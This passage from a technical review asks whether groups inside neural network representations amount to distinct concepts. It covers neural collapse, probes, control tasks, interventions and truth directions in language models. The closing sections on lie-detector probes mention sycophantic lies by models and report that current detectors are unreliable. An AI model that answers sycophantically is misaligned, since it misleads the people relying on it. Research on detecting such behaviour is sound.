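The relationship is a correlation, and the training settings could cause both the structure and the accuracy. For example, when only data augmentation changed, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, all four measures had a coefficient of 1.0 for the 20 broad classes. Augmentation may improve accuracy in some other way and increase the structure as a side effect. The coefficients for other settings varied widely. For batch size, the number of images processed before each update of the weights, unit selectivity had a coefficient of only 0.31. No experiment in this study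 changed the structure directly while holding everything else constant.

#### How the structure changes with depth

All four measures tended to rise with depth, but unit variation and distance variation dropped sharply in the penultimate layer. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer suspect that the network is drawing each class into a tight cluster there before the final classification. Unit selectivity and the subclass silhouette did not show this drop, because they compare distances or activations only within a broad class.

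A class can come close to collapse and still consist of clearly separate groups. Suppose a flower class contains two orchids with activations of 0 and 1 on a single unit, and two roses with activations of 7 and 8. If the next layer shrinks the whole class to a tenth of its size, the activations become 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8. The class's variation relative to all images falls if the other classes stay where they are, but the average silhouette of the two subclasses remains 0.86. Measuring both compactness and grouping avoids mistaking this shrinkage for a merge of the subclasses.

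These results seem at odds with those of Nguyen and Kornblith, who found that clusters within a class matched its finer classes only weakly. But the methods differ. Nguyen and Kornblith clustered complete representations without using the finer labels, while unit selectivity uses those labels to pick the 30 most selective units for each subclass. A few units can distinguish roses from tulips even if the distances between flower representations depend mostly on other differences.

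Unit selectivity reached a coefficient of 0.69 with just one unit per subclass. In one network trained only on broad categories, a unit gradually came to distinguish rockets from the rest of their category. Very few subclasses had a unit this selective.

*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (Carbonnelle, 2022) offers a possible mechanism. Carbonnelle trained simple networks on artificial data with known clusters and followed individual units. If some clusters of a class activated a unit more strongly than others at the start, training tended to widen the difference by raising the unit's average input for the strongest clusters and lowering it for the weakest. As a result, some units distinguished clusters within one class more strongly than clusters from different classes. This shows how groups can emerge without labels for them, although the artificial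 clusters are much cleaner than those in photographs.

#### Collapse and later use

Losing the structure inside a class can be a disadvantage if the network is later trained for a finer task. Hui and colleagues illustrate this with ten kinds of object sorted into two broad classes of five. If each broad class shrinks to a single point on new images, a classifier that receives only these points can't distinguish the five kinds within a class, so its accuracy on all ten kinds would be at most 20%.

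Real test images do not collapse this far, so Hui and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish animals from objects in CIFAR-10. They saved copies of it at several stages and then trained each copy to recognise eight separate kinds. Copies with more compact training classes were less accurate on the finer task. A similar experiment with odd and even digits gave the same pattern. However, the copies came from different stages of training, so something else that changed during training may have caused the difference.

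### Why a class need not collapse in a language model

Training rewards an image classifier for giving the same answer to every photograph of a dog, so the last layer doesn't need to preserve differences between dogs once the network has identified the class. Training a language model to predict the next token doesn't similarly favor representing all uses of "dog" alike.

Its last-layer representation h determines the probability of every possible next token v, usually through

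P(v) = exp(w_v · h) / Σᵤ exp(w_u · h),

where w_v is a list of weights for token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Two positions with the same h must therefore have exactly the same predictions. In "The dog chased the ball", a verb follows "dog". In "She fed the dog", the sentence ends. If all uses of "dog" collapsed to one point, the model would have to predict the same continuation in both places.

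Training might instead draw together positions with similar continuations, whatever their topic. These positions may still not collapse to a point, because most texts can continue in several ways, with probabilities that differ between texts. Collapse also depends on the length of training. Hui and colleagues point out that developers often train large language models for less than one pass through their data, so the models do not fit the training set closely enough to show collapse.

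He and Su found that their constant-factor rule does not appear to hold for BERT, an early language model. They suggest that BERT's layers may learn features of individual tokens, while the measurement required features of whole sentences. The same general problem arises for models that predict the next word, although BERT was trained to fill in missing words.

A class of nouns can spread out near the end of a language model without losing its common meaning, because the nouns may precede different kinds of words. Recording the next token for every example, along with properties such as length and topic, lets researchers check whether the next token explains the groups.

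### Subjects and answers in language models

This change from topic to continuation can be seen within one network when it answers multiple-choice questions. In the 2024 study of exam questions described earlier, Doimo and colleagues used the representation of the prompt's last token. The model's next token had to be A, B, C or D, so every question belonged to two classes, its subject and its answer.

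The researchers compared prompts with and without solved examples. They also fine-tuned the models, or trained them further on the task, until they were about as accurate as with five solved examples in the prompt. The table shows how well density peaks matched the 57 subjects.

| Model | Adjusted Rand index without examples | Highest index with five examples | Layer with the best match | Clusters with more than 80% from one subject |
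|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | About 0.25 | 0.82 | 4 of 32 | 75 of 77 |
| Llama 3 70B | About 0.25 | 0.72 | 7 of 80 | 53 of 69 |
| Mistral 7B | Below 0.18 | 0.63 | 5 of 32 | 43 of 53 |

Questions therefore came closest to separating by subject in the first sixth of each network. Solved examples also changed the shape of the profile. Llama 3 8B's profile went from a low, broad plateau lasting until about layer 13 with no examples to one tall, narrow peak near the start with five.

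The structure changed around the middle of the network. When Llama 3 8B received examples, the number of clusters fell from 60–70 in the first half to 10–20 after layer 16. In the second half, the groups reflected the answers more than the subjects. This was clearest in the fine-tuned models; the models that received examples had less distinct peaks in those layers. The answer groups may have become sharper because fine-tuning on four possible answers resembles training a classifier.

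A single subject, such as astronomy, would probably appear to form a group early and then mix with other subjects. The model could still represent the subject after this mixing, because density peaks reflect the largest differences between representations, and late in the network those may depend more on the answer than on the subject. A probe trained to recognise subjects in the late layers could test this.

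#### Shared text as an alternative explanation

The early groups may also be partly due to the prompts. Doimo and colleagues drew the solved examples from a set with only five per subject. If two questions on the same subject each come with five examples from that subject, their prompts share hundreds of words, perhaps in a different order. The last token's representation can depend on all of this text, so two astronomy questions may have similar representations because their prompts contain the same examples, even if the model represents the questions themselves differently.

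Without examples, the match with the subjects was weaker but still above chance, and it was higher in the models that answered more questions correctly. This suggests that shared text does not fully explain the match. Giving every question its own examples would show how much of the increase from 0.25 to 0.82 comes from the shared text.

The same problem arises whenever each category has its own prompt template. If every question about capitals begins "The capital of" and every question about authors begins "The author of", the categories can separate by wording alone. This is easier to detect when each category has several templates and the categories share similar wording where possible. One can also check whether the template predicts the clusters better than the category does.

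#### Profiles for single words

For words, the depth of a peak can depend heavily on the context the words appear in, as Schiekiera and colleagues found with nouns. A peak at a different depth from a published one is therefore evidence that two models organise nouns differently only if the contexts match.

Different uses of one word don't necessarily draw together with depth either. Pandey and colleagues found that the two meanings of words such as "bank" grow further apart in deeper layers. Neural collapse would predict the opposite if each word were a class, but the separation fits next-token training, since different words usually follow "bank" in its river and savings senses. Their results are averages over whole prompts, so a profile of the token "bank" alone would be a better comparison for someone studying individual nouns.

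## Deciding whether the groups are distinct concepts

Suppose photographs of dogs form two groups at one layer. The gap has passed the checks for chance, stability and nuisance properties, and the groups match indoor and outdoor settings. A tempting argument then runs as follows:

1. The network represents indoor and outdoor dogs as two separate groups.
2. It therefore treats them as two kinds of thing.
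3. It therefore has two concepts of dog.

Separate groups show that the network encodes the difference between them, but this is not enough to make them distinct concepts. A concept, in the sense used here, is a distinction that the network also uses, so the groups are distinct concepts only if later layers use the difference between them.

### Why encoding a difference is not enough

Suppose two networks each have a two-unit layer that puts indoor dogs at (5, −3) and outdoor dogs at (5, 3). One network computes only a dog score, which equals the first unit, so every dog scores 5 and the gap on the second unit has no effect. The other also computes an "outdoors" score, which equals the second unit, so indoor dogs get −3 and outdoor dogs get 3. The representations at this layer are identical, so no measure of distance or density on them could tell the two networks apart.

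If an output is a weighted sum of the units with weights w, moving a dog from one group to the other changes it by w · δ, where δ is the difference between the group centres. The clustering gives δ but contains no information about w.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar gap between encoding and use in real language models. Laubrock asked six base models, trained only to predict text, and their post-trained versions, trained further as assistants, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes trained on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

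Some research defines concepts without requiring that the network use them. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey et al., 2026) treats dense clusters of token representations as concepts. It finds the clusters with UMAP and HDBSCAN and uses them to compare layers and models, and the definition is adequate for that purpose. A language model then judged what best explained each cluster in two of the networks. It attributed 93% of the clusters in one and 96% in the other to the input alone, and the rest to both the input and the next token. Later layers may still use a cluster that reflects the input, but the cluster's existence doesn't show that they do.

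### Random halves that end up apart

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) split each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two labels by assigning every photograph to one or the other at random, with equal probability, so the two groups did not differ in kind. They called this data set Fine CIFAR-10 and trained networks on its 20 labels.

Early in training, the last-layer representations moved towards ten clusters, one for each original class. Once the networks labelled every training image correctly, the representations collapsed into 20 clusters, two for each class, even though one half of a class, such as cats, was no different in kind from the other. The original classes were still detectable, because the two halves of a class remained closer to each other than to other classes.

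A network trained this way gives the two halves different labels, so it does use the difference between them, but it can only do this by memorising which photographs belong to which half. A new photograph of a cat contains no information about the result of a coin toss, so no network could assign new cats to the two halves with better than 50% accuracy. The missing premise therefore has to hold for new members of the class as well as for training examples.

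### Merged classes that only look collapsed

A compact class is not necessarily a single concept, either. For Coarse CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes into five pairs: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until neural collapse appeared. The variability ratio was close to 0, so by that measure aeroplanes and dogs had become one compact class.

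The small remaining variation still separated them. Yang and colleagues recovered the original classes as follows:

1. Take the last-layer representations of the training images and reduce each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE.
2. Divide each merged class into two clusters with k-means.
3. Treat the ten clusters as labels and train a linear classifier to predict them from the full representations.
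4. Test the classifier on new images, try every way of matching the ten clusters to the ten original classes, and report the best result.

The classifier reached over 93% accuracy, close to that of the same network trained on all ten labels. If the clusters had split each pair at random, the classifier could have identified the right pair and then guessed, for an accuracy of about 50%. Trying every matching would raise this only slightly.

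Yang and colleagues supplied the number of subclusters, so their experiment does not show that anyone could discover the number from the representations. t-SNE can exaggerate gaps, but this matters less than usual here because t-SNE did not use the original labels and so could not have produced the match with them. Yang and colleagues saw the subclusters in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks, and the subclusters were clearer at some learning rates than at others.

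The subclasses also have to differ enough. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, bicycles mixed with motorcycles but separated from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also mixed. The subclasses separated much better when they were grouped into broad categories at random, which agrees with the results of Nguyen and Kornblith.

Coarse CIFAR-10 shows that a class can look collapsed and still contain readable distinctions, but not that the network uses them at that layer. The final step gives aeroplanes and dogs the same label. Earlier layers presumably needed different features to recognise the two, so the difference may be left over from those layers.

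### Fragmented linearity

Groups can lie apart and still share a concept direction, as the first section explained. Sonthalia and colleagues looked for shared directions in ten families of concepts: number, age, object identity and seven attributes such as cleanliness and wetness. They compared several settings for each. The settings for number were dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres, and those for cleanliness included carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms.

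Within one setting S, they matched n images of "two" with n images of "three" so that the total distance between partners was as small as possible. Let Δₖ be the difference between the representations of the k-th pair, and v₋ₖ the average of all the other differences. The direction consistency within the setting is

DC(S) = (1/n) Σ cos(Δₖ, v₋ₖ).

Leaving out the k-th pair prevents it from agreeing with itself. Across settings, v_S is the average difference in S, and the formula compares it with the n′ differences Δ′ₜ in another setting S′:

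DC(S, S′) = (1/n′) Σ cos(Δ′ₜ, v_S).

A value of 1 means that every step points the same way, and random steps give about 0. The fragmentation score for m settings is the share of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of settings in which DC(S, S′) is not significantly above the value for random pairs of images:

fragmentation = (number of pairs with p ≥ 0.05/m²) / (m(m − 1)).

Sonthalia and colleagues ran 2,530 tests within settings and 13,984 across them on 46 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector. The rates of 99.1% and 52.2% in the first section come from these tests. The fragmentation score differed greatly between an ordinary supervised classifier and CLIP.

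| Step and network | Cosines within a setting | Significant cosines across settings | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to three, supervised | 0.45 to 0.59 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Two to three, CLIP | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0 |
| Clean to dirty, supervised | 0.20 to 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Clean to dirty, CLIP | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.09 to 0.25 | 0.08 |

The captions in CLIP's training data may explain part of the contrast, because the word "three" can accompany both a digit and a hand. But CLIP and the supervised network also differ in other ways, and Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim a cause. Among the 46 encoders, those with more consistent directions within settings also tended to have more consistent directions across settings, with Kendall coefficients between 0.38 and 0.89.

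Fragmentation can be 0 even when one direction works better in some settings than in others. CLIP's cosines across settings were all significant, but much lower than those within a setting. In the supervised network, a cosine of 0.03 was enough to count as shared.

The study covers only the final embedding of each network, so it does not show whether the directions agree at an earlier layer or diverge on the way to the final one.

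The pairs are also only approximate. Sonthalia and colleagues matched images by distance in the same space they were testing, assuming that nearby images differ only in the concept. The matching does not affect the average direction, because the differences add up to the sum over the images of "three" minus the sum over the images of "two", however the images are paired. It does change the individual differences and therefore the cosines. The random pairs used as a baseline are unmatched, so part of the advantage over the baseline may come from the matching. Matching two random halves of the images of "two" in the same way would provide a stricter comparison.

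Finally, the score counts every non-significant result as fragmentation, so it depends on sample size. Suppose the cosines average 0.05 for the concept and 0 for random pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. With 30 pairs of each kind, the difference is about one standard error, which counts as fragmentation. With 1000 pairs of each kind, the same difference is 5.6 standard errors, and the network counts as sharing the direction. The score also depends on the number of settings, because the significance threshold drops from 0.003 for four settings to 0.0005 for ten.

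Object identity had the highest rate of significant results across settings, but it also had about 151 images per class and setting, while the seven attributes had 30. Sample size can't explain all the variation, however, because the rate was 85.5% for the step from foggy to sunny and 18.3% for the step from dry to wet, both with 30 images.

### Testing whether a probe transfers

A transfer test checks whether the network encodes the class the same way in both groups. For example, a probe trained to separate indoor dogs from indoor cats can be applied to outdoor dogs and cats. If it still separates them, indoor and outdoor dogs share at least one difference from cats that the probe can read, even if the two groups of dogs lie far apart.

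Sonthalia and colleagues used their concept directions as probes in this way. A direction learned from one setting classified images from another more accurately in networks with higher consistency across settings, but they needed ten labelled images from the new setting to place the boundary between the two classes. A transfer test should therefore evaluate the direction separately from the threshold. If outdoor scenes raise every probe score by 4, a fixed threshold may label all outdoor animals as dogs even though the dogs still score higher than the cats. Measuring the chance that a random outdoor dog scores above a random outdoor cat avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

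A failed transfer is harder to interpret. As noted earlier, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements nearly failed on sycophantic lies, yet one probe trained on all domains worked on both. When transfer fails, one should therefore train a single probe on both groups and test it on new members of each. If this joint probe succeeds, the groups share a direction that the narrow probe missed.

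Comparing the weights of two probes is a poor substitute. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between probe directions explained only 56% of the variation in transfer. A version that takes the data into account explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Suppose one unit has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 0.01, and the probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, which suggests that they have nothing in common. But the second unit hardly varies, so their scores have a correlation of 0.9998.

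### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving the probe a second task with random answers. If the real task is to name a word's part of speech, the control task assigns each word a random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always get tag 7. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

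Suppose a large probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random tags, while a small one scores 92% and 60%. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 32 for the small one, so the small probe's result is better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found low selectivity for popular probes on ELMo, an early language model. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but those on the second were much more selective.

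A control task requires items that recur. For example, one could use several photographs of each of 200 dogs, assign each dog a random label, and test the probe on new photographs of the same dogs. If the probe predicts these labels nearly as well as it predicts indoor and outdoor settings, it may be recognising individual dogs or their homes.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe's result could be luck, rather than how much the probe could achieve by memorising, which a control task measures. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) looked for a single axis that separates true from false statements in a small language model. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the best layer scored 0.938, where 0.5 is guessing. Vicidomini then swapped "true" and "false" at random within the pairs 200 times and recorded the best layer's score each time, much like the correction for many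 layers described earlier. The shuffled scores averaged 0.588 and none reached 0.938, so luck does not explain the result.

### Moving and removing the dividing direction

None of these tests shows that the network uses the difference. To find that out, one has to change the representation, run the remaining layers and observe the output. If v is a unit vector along the line between the group centres and μ is the mean of the class, the two basic interventions are

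- moving: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the size of the move
- removing: h′ = h − ((h − μ) · v)v, which gives every member the average value along v.

Moving an indoor dog's activation along the line between the two centres, by the distance between them, puts it where the outdoor dogs are in that direction. Removing the direction eliminates the difference between the groups along it. A change in output after the move shows that later layers can respond to the direction, while a change after the removal normally means they depend on it. Both tests need a comparison with changes of the same size in random directions, because a large enough change in almost any direction will alter the output.

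An intervention can also give misleading results. It may move a point to where no real photograph lies, and the network's response there may be unrelated to its ordinary behaviour. Activation patching avoids this by replacing the representation with that of a real input, but a real photograph of a dog outdoors also differs in breed and pose. If an intervention has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, because it may hold the same information along another direction. The researcher may also have measured the wrong output. A classifier with no label for lawns or sofas may use the setting only when the class is in doubt.

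*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted a direction for negation from English sentences and applied it in four languages, including English. Adding the direction flipped a sentence's polarity in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and language, and removing it did so in 77% to 99%. Sentences in the four languages might well form separate clusters, but that would be poor evidence for four concepts of negation, because the models evidently respond to much the same negation signal in every language.

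### Large differences need not be important ones

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann object to inferring a feature's importance from the geometry of a representation. They trained networks to compute several features of the same inputs and tried to give each feature the same role in the task. The networks learned all the features equally well, but some features took up much more of the variance in the representation. Features that were simple or learned first tended to take up more.

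The gap between indoor and outdoor dogs may therefore be wide because the difference is easy to compute, while a difference that matters more to the output hardly affects the distances. Suppose the two groups lie 6 apart on a unit with an output weight of 0, and 0.1 apart on another with a weight of 100. Clustering finds only the first difference, even though the second changes the output by 10.

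Interventions partly address this problem because they measure the effect on the output directly. But researchers usually choose which direction to test by looking for large differences, so they may never test one along which the groups differ only slightly. To guard against this, they can also calculate which small changes to the representation alter the output most, then check whether the groups differ along those directions.

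### Defect or useful detail

Researchers also disagree about whether a network that holds a category in several pieces has learned it badly. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that it may have. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture. People had evolved some of these networks over many generations by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked. The researchers used gradient descent, the standard method, to train the others to draw the same pictures.

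The evolved and trained networks produced matching pictures but had different internal structures. The evolved networks tended to represent a regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, once and use it throughout the picture. The trained networks rebuilt it in separate pieces and mixed it with unrelated features. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. They suspect that large models have it too and that it harms generalisation, creativity and later learning. This remains a hypothesis for large models, and a network that draws one picture is very different from a classifier or a language model.

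However, networks with more structure inside their classes were often more accurate, as described in the previous section. The subclusters in Coarse CIFAR-10 also preserved information that a later, finer-grained task could use.

These findings may concern different kinds of representation. In a fractured representation, the network computes the same property separately in each piece, while in a detailed one it computes the property once and also records how the members differ. Clustering gives two groups in both cases, but combining a probe with an intervention can distinguish the cases. If the representation is detailed, a dog probe trained on one group should also work on the other. If it is fractured, the probe should fail on the other group, and changing one group's dog direction should have little effect on the other group.

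If the class fractures, the practical consequence would be that what a network learns about one group doesn't carry over to the other. An experiment by Laubrock comes close to testing this. Adding 2000 correctly labelled judgements about the authorship of news texts to a model's training data improved its answers for newspaper and textbook passages, but reversed its answers for chat messages, so that it tended to take human messages for AI ones. A probe trained on news texts in the base model showed the same reversal. The model had apparently learned to use a direction that separates human from AI news, and that direction points the other way for chats.

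Fragmentation also seems avoidable, since CLIP shows much less of it than the supervised network. Calling fragmentation a defect requires evidence that a lower fragmentation score causes better generalisation, and nobody appears to have shown this.

### True and false statements

A lie detector for language models has to separate true statements from false ones. Here the class is "true statements", and its known subgroups include affirmative statements ("The city of Paris is in France"), negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") and arithmetic.

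#### Does one direction serve all kinds of statement?

Whether affirmative and negated statements are distinct concepts depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements was nearly perfect on new affirmative statements but scored close to 0 on negated ones. It ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked for both.

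A probe that only detects whether a city and a country belong together would behave like the early probes. "Paris" and "France" match in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France." Poulis and colleagues likewise suggest that the early probes capture surface features rather than truth.

Vicidomini's measurements show that a general direction can exist even when a direction fitted to one kind of statement fails on another. Let t_A be the average true affirmative statement minus the average false one, and t_N the same difference for negated statements. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, so the two differences point partly in opposite directions. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The sum t_A + t_N scored 0.954 on negated statements.

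If t_A and t_N have the same length, a cosine of −0.415 puts them 115° apart, and their sum lies about 57° from each. A step from false to true therefore has a positive component along the sum for both kinds of statement. The transfer failed because it used t_A alone, so the failure does not show that the model lacks a common direction.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had proposed that truth occupies a plane with two directions, one that works for every statement and one that reverses when a statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues found that this describes only part of the network. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which the earlier study had used, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. Researchers who examined different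 layers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

Probes transfer less well to harder statements. A probe trained to judge whether exactly two of two listed cities are in France scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The longer lists therefore contain a detectable difference between true and false that the first probe missed. Poulis and colleagues also found that when they asked the model whether a statement is correct, the directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question. Ordinary cosine similarity can exaggerate such a change, but the probes' scores also dropped sharply in some layers.

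Vicidomini similarly found that scores fell on more varied data. On well-known facts, the single axis scored 0.938 and a full linear probe scored 0.989. On a mixture of two data sets, they scored 0.638 and 0.841. The single axis evidently falls much further behind the probe when it has to cover different material, at least in this small model.

#### Is it truth that the probes detect?

A probe can pass a transfer test by tracking something that accompanies truth in both groups. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three data sets in which truth and a possible confounder vary in opposite directions, so a probe should work only if it tracks truth rather than the confounder. Many existing probes strongly tracked other properties, such as whether the model was following its instructions or how likely its response was. One simple linear probe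 did best overall, but von Klinski and colleagues consider current lie detectors far from reliable.

Even the choice of final token can create a false signal. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop and read the representation at that token. Without the full stop, the last token was the word that made the sentence true or false, and the probe scored slightly above chance at the input layer, before the model had computed anything.

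#### Does the model use the difference?

As described in the first section, Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along general and domain-specific truth directions. They used 1024 factual questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and removed the general directions before finding the specific ones. The specific directions worked well in their own domain but performed close to chance in others, so the model encodes both general and domain-specific differences.

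Shifting along the specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, while shifting along the general one lowered them by about 7%. These results aren't enough to conclude that the model has several concepts of truth and ignores the general one, because the effects are small and every question was factual. The general direction also came partly from sycophantic answers, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered performance even more than the general one did.

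Laubrock's experiment with negated statements gives the clearest example of the missing premise. Probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every base and post-trained model. Yet several base models did not use this information in their answers until post-training corrected the problem. To locate the correction, Laubrock swapped internal states between the base and post-trained versions of a model. From the middle layers onward, the correction was in the positions after the statement, where the model computes its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement also contributed, strongly in one of the four models examined.

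By the strict definition, the truth of a negated statement was therefore a concept in the post-trained models but not in several of the base models, at least for this task. A probe could read it equally well in both groups of models, and no measure of the distance between the statements would have revealed the difference.

For simple factual statements, the evidence favours a common truth direction from the middle layers on, so there is little reason to call affirmative and negated truth two concepts there. Whether post-trained models use that direction to answer remains untested. For counting, arithmetic and sycophantic answers, the evidence does not yet show whether there is one concept or several.

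### What each combination of results allows

In the table, "split" means a gap within the class that has passed the earlier checks. "Transfer" means that a probe for the class, or a joint probe, works across the groups. "Causal effect" means that changing the difference between the groups alters the output for new inputs more than a random change of the same size does. If there is no split, the groups are subgroups chosen by a known property, such as setting.

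| Split | Transfer | Causal effect | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The network distinguishes two kinds within one category and uses the distinction. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The network encodes two groups that share a readable feature of the class. Nothing shows that it uses the difference between them. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The network probably has two distinct concepts under one label, at this layer and for the outputs tested. |
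| Yes | No | No | The network encodes the class differently in the two groups, with no sign that the difference between them matters to the output. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The network uses a property that varies within one category, without a gap. |
| No | Yes | No | The tests give no reason to divide the category. |
| No | No | Yes | The network uses a difference within the class and may process its parts differently, but they do not form separate groups. |
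| No | No | No | The probes found no common feature of the class. The network may not treat it as a category at this layer, or the feature may not be linear. |
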